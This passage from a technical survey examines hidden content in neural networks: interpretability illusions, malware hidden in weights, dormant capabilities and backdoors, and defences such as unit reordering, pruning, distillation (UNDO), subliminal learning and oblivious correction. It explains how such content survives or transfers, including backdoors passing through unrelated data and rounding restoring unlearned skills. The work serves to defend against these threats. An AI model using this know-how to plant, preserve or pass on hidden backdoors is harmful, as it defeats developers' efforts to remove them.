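Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given "Lisa and Max went to the park and Max gave a flower to", the model predicts "Lisa", partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had traced this behaviour to certain attention heads. They used gradient descent to search for a direction carrying the position information in an MLP outside that explanation. Patching the whole MLP increased the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.4, but patching only that direction reduced it by about 1.3, as if the MLP were an important part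 of the mechanism.

About half of this direction lay in the null space of the MLP's output matrix, and removing that half made the patch about 3.3 times weaker. The null-space half held most of the position information, and the other half could affect the output. The search also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. For this test, Makelov and colleagues kept the real MLP, patched the random one, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output.

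Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive, desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The null-space component is weak evidence on its own, because this MLP has 3,072 hidden units and writes to 768 dimensions. The null space therefore takes up at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions, and even a random direction would lie mostly in it. The test with random weights is stronger evidence, because those weights had learned nothing about names.

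The illusion matters for dormant capabilities because searching for an effective intervention can create behaviour that the model never produces by itself. Finding one shows that the model can be made to produce the output, but part of the ability may come from the search.

### Describing a network without its inert directions

The methods above try to work around the network's inert directions. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed removing many of these directions first, by describing each layer in new coordinates called the interaction basis. This basis leaves out directions in which the activations are always zero and directions that do not affect the output. It does not deal with the third source of freedom they describe, ReLUs that fire on the same inputs. The remaining coordinates are meant to make the connections between neighbouring layers as simple as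 possible. If the step from one layer to the next is linear, each coordinate affects only one coordinate in the next layer.

The matrices W and W′ show how a change of coordinates can lose hidden content. Every activation vector in the data is a combination of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so two coordinates are enough to describe it. W and W′ both map these two vectors to (1, 3) and (2, 4), so in the new coordinates both become the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The interaction basis uses different coordinates for the same plane, so it cannot recover the difference between W and W′. Changing coordinates in this way makes a network simpler to study because it discards whatever the data does not use.

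A companion paper tested a refined version called the local interaction basis. In an image classifier and a network that does modular addition, this basis gave features that mattered more to the computation and had fewer connections than those from principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing coordinates. In language models, its features were not substantially easier to interpret and did not have substantially fewer connections. One possible reason is that a basis cannot have more directions than the layer has dimensions, while language models seem to represent many more features than that. VPD avoids this limit by allowing more parts than dimensions.

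### Which methods could find which content

Most of the entries below are inferred from what each method examines, because most of the studies above did not test these methods on deliberately hidden content. The exceptions are Sharma and Trivedi's experiment on unlearned models and the TrojAI programme's tests of classifiers on backdoored models.

| Method | Watermark made of symmetries | Disconnected capability | Backdoor with an unknown trigger |
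|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | No (reasoning) | Only if they read the hidden units (reasoning) | Only if the data contains the trigger (reasoning) |
| Interventions on activations | No (reasoning) | No (reasoning), but they can partly restore suppressed knowledge (experiment) | May activate it without showing what triggers it (reasoning) |
| VPD | No (reasoning) | Included in the weights, but may have no part of its own (reasoning) | Included in the weights, but may have no part of its own (reasoning) |
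| Virtual weights | No (reasoning) | No, if the transcoder reproduces only the MLP's output (reasoning) | Possibly, but hard to tell from interference (reasoning) |
| Interaction basis | No (reasoning) | No, discards it (reasoning) | No, discards it unless the data contains the trigger (reasoning) |
| Classifiers that read weights | No for reordered units, whose order is random anyway (reasoning) | Unknown | Often in small models, much less reliably in large ones (experiment) |

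## Can hidden content be removed without being found?

Since no method reliably finds every kind of hidden content, a defender could alter every model in ways that would destroy anything hidden in it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The table compares four ways to remove hidden content without finding it. Most of the experiments tested only stored data or unlearned skills, so the entries for dormant capabilities and backdoors are partly inferred from how each method works.

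| Method | Watermarks and stored data | Dormant capability | Backdoor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Erases data written in the order, scrambles data at fixed positions | Leaves it | Leaves it | Small rounding differences |
| Rounding, pruning or noise | Erases fragile data, can leave error-corrected data | Usually leaves it | Usually leaves it | Lower accuracy if the changes are large |
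| Distillation into random weights | Erases data held only in the weights | Erases it if it has no effect on the outputs | Probably erases it if no trigger appears in the data | Up to a full training run |
| Correcting predictions with random queries | Leaves it in the model | Leaves it in the model | Neutralises it for some simple functions | Extra queries, larger errors |

### Reordering the units

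Software that extracts hidden data from a model's weights usually reads each piece from a fixed position. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) moves the pieces by shuffling the hidden units within each MLP and shuffling groups of attention heads. This moves about 60% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B.

They tested reordering on MaleficNet, an existing scheme for hiding malware in a model. MaleficNet spreads each bit over many weights and adds error-correcting codes, so the data can survive moderate damage. The data can't be read if a signal-to-noise measure falls below 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, the measure was between 6.9 and 7.8 for nine malware samples, and reordering lowered it to between −0.9 and −2.1. Reordering also lowered it below zero in all four image networks tested, and changed their accuracy by at most 0.002 percentage points.

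Gilkarov and Dubin also give a proof that hidden data is very unlikely to survive, but it assumes that each weight stays in place or moves independently of the others. All the weights in a row or an attention head move together, which matters when there are few heads to reorder. TinyLlama has four key-value heads per layer, so data stored within one head's block stays where it was in 6 of the 24 possible orders.

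*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) confirmed this weakness. NeuPerm's reordering destroyed MaleficNet data in every trial in TinyLlama's MLPs, but in only 77% of trials in a query matrix. It never destroyed data in the embedding matrix, which NeuPerm does not reorder.

Wood and Stringer also reordered the coordinates of the residual stream, which moves weights in every matrix, and used only orders in which nothing stays in its original place. These two changes destroyed the data in every trial. Reordering the residual stream doesn't change the order of the hidden units, so removing data stored in that order requires reordering the units too. In a test on Mistral 7B, an image file stored in the order of the units and coordinates was unreadable after both were reordered.

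Reordering changed the outputs only slightly. In the worst of five trials on Mistral 7B, the reordered model's most likely next token matched the original's at 98.61% of positions, compared with 98.43% after mild 8-bit rounding. Measured by KL divergence, reordering changed the predictions about twice as much as the 8-bit rounding did. In TinyLlama, the differences almost vanished with 32-bit arithmetic, so they came from rounding errors in the arithmetic.

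*Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) uses a slower method than NeuPerm. It reorders each layer's weights and then restores the order of the layer's outputs every time the model runs, which increased running time by 26% to 48%. NeuPerm avoids this slowdown by changing the next matrix to match the new order.

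Reordering erases information stored only in the order, but data written in the values of the weights remains in scrambled form. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point out that an attacker could sort the weights by value before writing the data, then sort them again to read it. Someone with the original model could also match its units to the reordered ones, as De Sousa Trias and colleagues did for watermarks.

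Rescaling the units by random factors would also disturb the values, because the computer has to round the new weights. Multiplying a weight by 1.1 usually changes its low-order bits, while multiplying by 2 changes only its exponent. None of these three studies tested rescaling, and it cannot be applied to W_gate in a gated MLP.

Reordering or rescaling units cannot remove a backdoor, because both preserve the network's output on every input, including the trigger. The toy unit with input weights (7, −4) and output weight 0 also keeps its dormant computation after reordering. A weight change prepared for its old position would miss it, but someone who located the unit could still connect it by giving it a nonzero output weight.

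### Rounding, pruning and noise

Rounding the weights to fewer bits overwrites data in their low-order bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and adding noise shifts all of them slightly. Unlike reordering, these methods change the function the network computes, so they can erase hidden content only if it is destroyed by changes small enough to keep the model working properly.

Gilkarov and Dubin found no noise level that disrupted the data hidden by MaleficNet and left the image networks usable. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 barely affected the networks' accuracy or the hidden data. At 0.001, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 48.8%. Disrupting the data took a standard deviation of 0.1, which reduced every image network's accuracy to about 0.1%.

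Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested pruning and retraining on five sizes of ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Treatment | Networks in which the data was destroyed | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weights pruned | None | 97% to 100% |
| 75% of the weights pruned | The three largest | 76% to 93% |
| 90% of the weights pruned | All but the smallest | 13% to 43% |
| Retrained for 50 epochs | One | 99% to 100% |
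| Units reordered | All | 100% |

In the smallest network, the hidden data survived even after 95% of the weights were pruned, which left the network with only 22% of its accuracy. Gilkarov and Dubin found that pruning harmed accuracy far more. Pruning just 1% of ResNet50's weights reduced its accuracy to 55.4%. The two studies may have used different methods to choose which weights to prune, and ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10.

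Gilkarov and Dubin suggest that rounding the weights may defeat MaleficNet, but did not test this. Whether data stored in the order of the units survives rounding depends on how that order is recovered. The watermarks of Fernandez and colleagues survived rounding to 3 bits because the owner compared the model with the original weights. The data Wood and Stringer stored would not survive, because reading it requires sorting the exact values. Rounding and reordering together should therefore erase more than either alone.

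None of these three studies measured the effect on backdoors, but the earlier matrix W′ shows why small changes are unlikely to remove one. On the input (1, 0, 0), its added weights change the output from (1, 0) to (6, −2). Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight would typically move this output by 0.1 per entry, leaving the backdoor intact. Noise large enough to hide a shift of 5 would also obscure the ordinary outputs, which range from 1 to 7.

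Rounding should do more damage to a backdoor that depends on extreme precision, such as the secret-vector backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues.

A change aimed at unused directions could work better than random noise. Without knowing the trigger, we can remove from each row of W′ the part perpendicular to all the activations in the data. The rows become (0, 1, 1) and (2/3, 5/3, 7/3). The outputs on the data stay the same, but (1, 0, 0) now gives (0, 2/3) instead of the planted output.

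However, the original matrix gave (1, 0) on that input, so the method also erased legitimate behaviour on inputs outside the data. The loss can be large: when Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components from a language model, it became worse at mathematics. The method also wouldn't remove a backdoor that uses the same directions as ordinary inputs.

Rounding weights can restore a capability that unlearning suppressed. For example, if unlearning lowers an important weight from 1 to 0.9, rounding to the nearest 0.25 returns it to 1.

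### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

Distillation can remove hidden content because the new network (the student) starts with different weights and learns only from the outputs of the old one (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues used distillation to make unlearning harder to reverse (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025).

They first showed that two models can have nearly identical outputs but retain different amounts of hidden knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other with random weights.

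Both students learned to match the teacher's predictions closely. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the student with random starting weights, which learned at about the same rate as the model that had never been trained on Korean. Training the bilingual student to imitate a teacher without Korean ability had suppressed its Korean without removing it.

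A developer usually has no model that lacks only the unwanted knowledge, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They tried three unlearning methods, on Korean and on multiplication and division. To test how quickly each model relearned the skill, they fine-tuned it for 500 steps at ten learning rates and judged it by its fastest recovery. In each case, a randomly initialized student distilled from the unlearned model relearned the skill more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained without the relevant data.

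The protection from distillation depended on how well the first step had worked. One method, MaxEnt, left the arithmetic model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another, RMU, left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distillation gave less protection after RMU than after MaxEnt.

The students trained for as many steps as the original models had, which would be very expensive for a large model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

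(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

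The benefit was less clear on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove weapons-relevant knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning in every setting tested but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

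Distillation into random weights should also erase a watermark made of symmetries, because the teacher's outputs don't depend on the order of its units. UNDO may not erase it. For Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and doesn't reorder the units. They would probably stay in that order during the repair, as they usually do in fine-tuning.

Distillation would remove a capability that is already disconnected from the outputs without the unlearning step, because the teacher's outputs contain no information about it. It would probably remove a backdoor too if the distillation data contained no triggers and the backdoor had no effect on other inputs. Lee and colleagues tested neither case. The second condition doesn't always hold, since the whale backdoor described earlier slightly raised the probability of "whale" even on ordinary text.

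### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed that small effects on a model's outputs can be enough to transfer a trait to another model, which they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard everything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on what remains. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

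Cloud and colleagues explain this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument considers one output. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let g(x) be the gradient of the output on input x. The two outputs then differ by about g(x)·Δ. A training step of rate η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

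η · (g(x)·Δ) · g(x)

The dot product of this movement with Δ is η·(g(x)·Δ)², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, even if x is unrelated to the trait.

For example, let Δ = (0.1, 0.4) and suppose the second weight controls the preference for cats. If a number prompt has the gradient (1, 1), the outputs differ by 0.5. With η = 0.1, both of the student's weights rise by 0.05, which strengthens its preference for cats. If the gradient is (4, −1), however, g(x)·Δ = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and the prompt doesn't change the student's weights.

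Subliminal learning can therefore pass hidden content to the student only if that content has some effect, however small, on the teacher's outputs for the unrelated training data.

The argument no longer holds if the student starts from unrelated weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer in that case. Tang, Anand and Paulo did find some transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They fine-tuned small language models on number sequences and counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control student did.

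| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but having one makes a large difference. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

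Sharing a starting point with the teacher no longer helped consistently when students learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, which is also how Lee and colleagues distil. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this signal was easy to see, because the teacher gave animal names a higher probability even where the text mentioned no animals. When Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

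Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Qwen2.5-7B's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only to 12.9% without that prompt. The effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA update and disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues saw transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, so the effect does not always require LoRA.

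These experiments mostly test simple preferences, which may transfer more easily than a complex skill such as Korean. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites research in which backdoors transferred to students this way. Starting the student from random weights is therefore safer than starting from the teacher's base model, though it takes more compute. UNDO's damaged copy keeps part of the teacher's weights, so it may be more exposed to this kind of transfer.

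### Correcting a model without inspecting it

Distillation provides no proof that a backdoor is gone. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal can work for some simple tasks, even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. Their defence relies on a known pattern in the correct answers to compute the answer for one input from the model's answers to others.

Suppose the correct answer is always 2x + 1, but an attacker has made the model return 100 instead of 7 for x = 3. The defender runs the model on two random inputs instead of 3, such as 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The straight line through these points gives 7 at x = 3. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of such pairs include a wrong answer, so the defender repeats the process with new pairs and takes the median result.

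When the model has many inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues' method has the defender pick two points on a random line through the input of interest, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. The attacker then cannot predict where the defender will query the model. This is the main difference from randomised smoothing, an existing defence that averages the model's answers near the original input. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers throughout that region.

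The drawback is a larger error, because the two points tend to lie far from the input of interest. For an input of n numbers, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to keep the final error below δ. With n = 100 and δ = 1, that is 0.0005. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the method needs no labelled data. There is also a version for polynomials, but its errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

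This procedure corrects one prediction at a time and doesn't change the original model, so any watermark or dormant capability remains in it. For another class of functions, Goldwasser and colleagues build a complete replacement model. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and any function of them can be written as a weighted sum of products of their entries, such as x1·x3. The method requires every product that matters to have a weight above some threshold, as in shallow decision trees.

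Any accurate model must give large weights to the same products of inputs, whatever its backdoor does. If the correct answer is x1·x3, reversing the output on one input in a million changes that product's weight by only 0.000002. The defender queries the model to find the important products, estimates their weights from clean labelled data, and builds a replacement model from them. The replacement is almost independent of the attacker's choices and contains none of the original model's weights.

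Both guarantees assume that the correct answers nearly follow the chosen pattern and that the inputs are uniformly distributed. The model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with labelled examples. The attacker may therefore choose the trigger but not the task. Christiano and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumptions in their game, where the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs but the trigger is random.

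Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models. Applying such techniques to a language model would require a rule for working out the right answer to one prompt from the answers to other, randomly chosen prompts, and the paper does not provide one.
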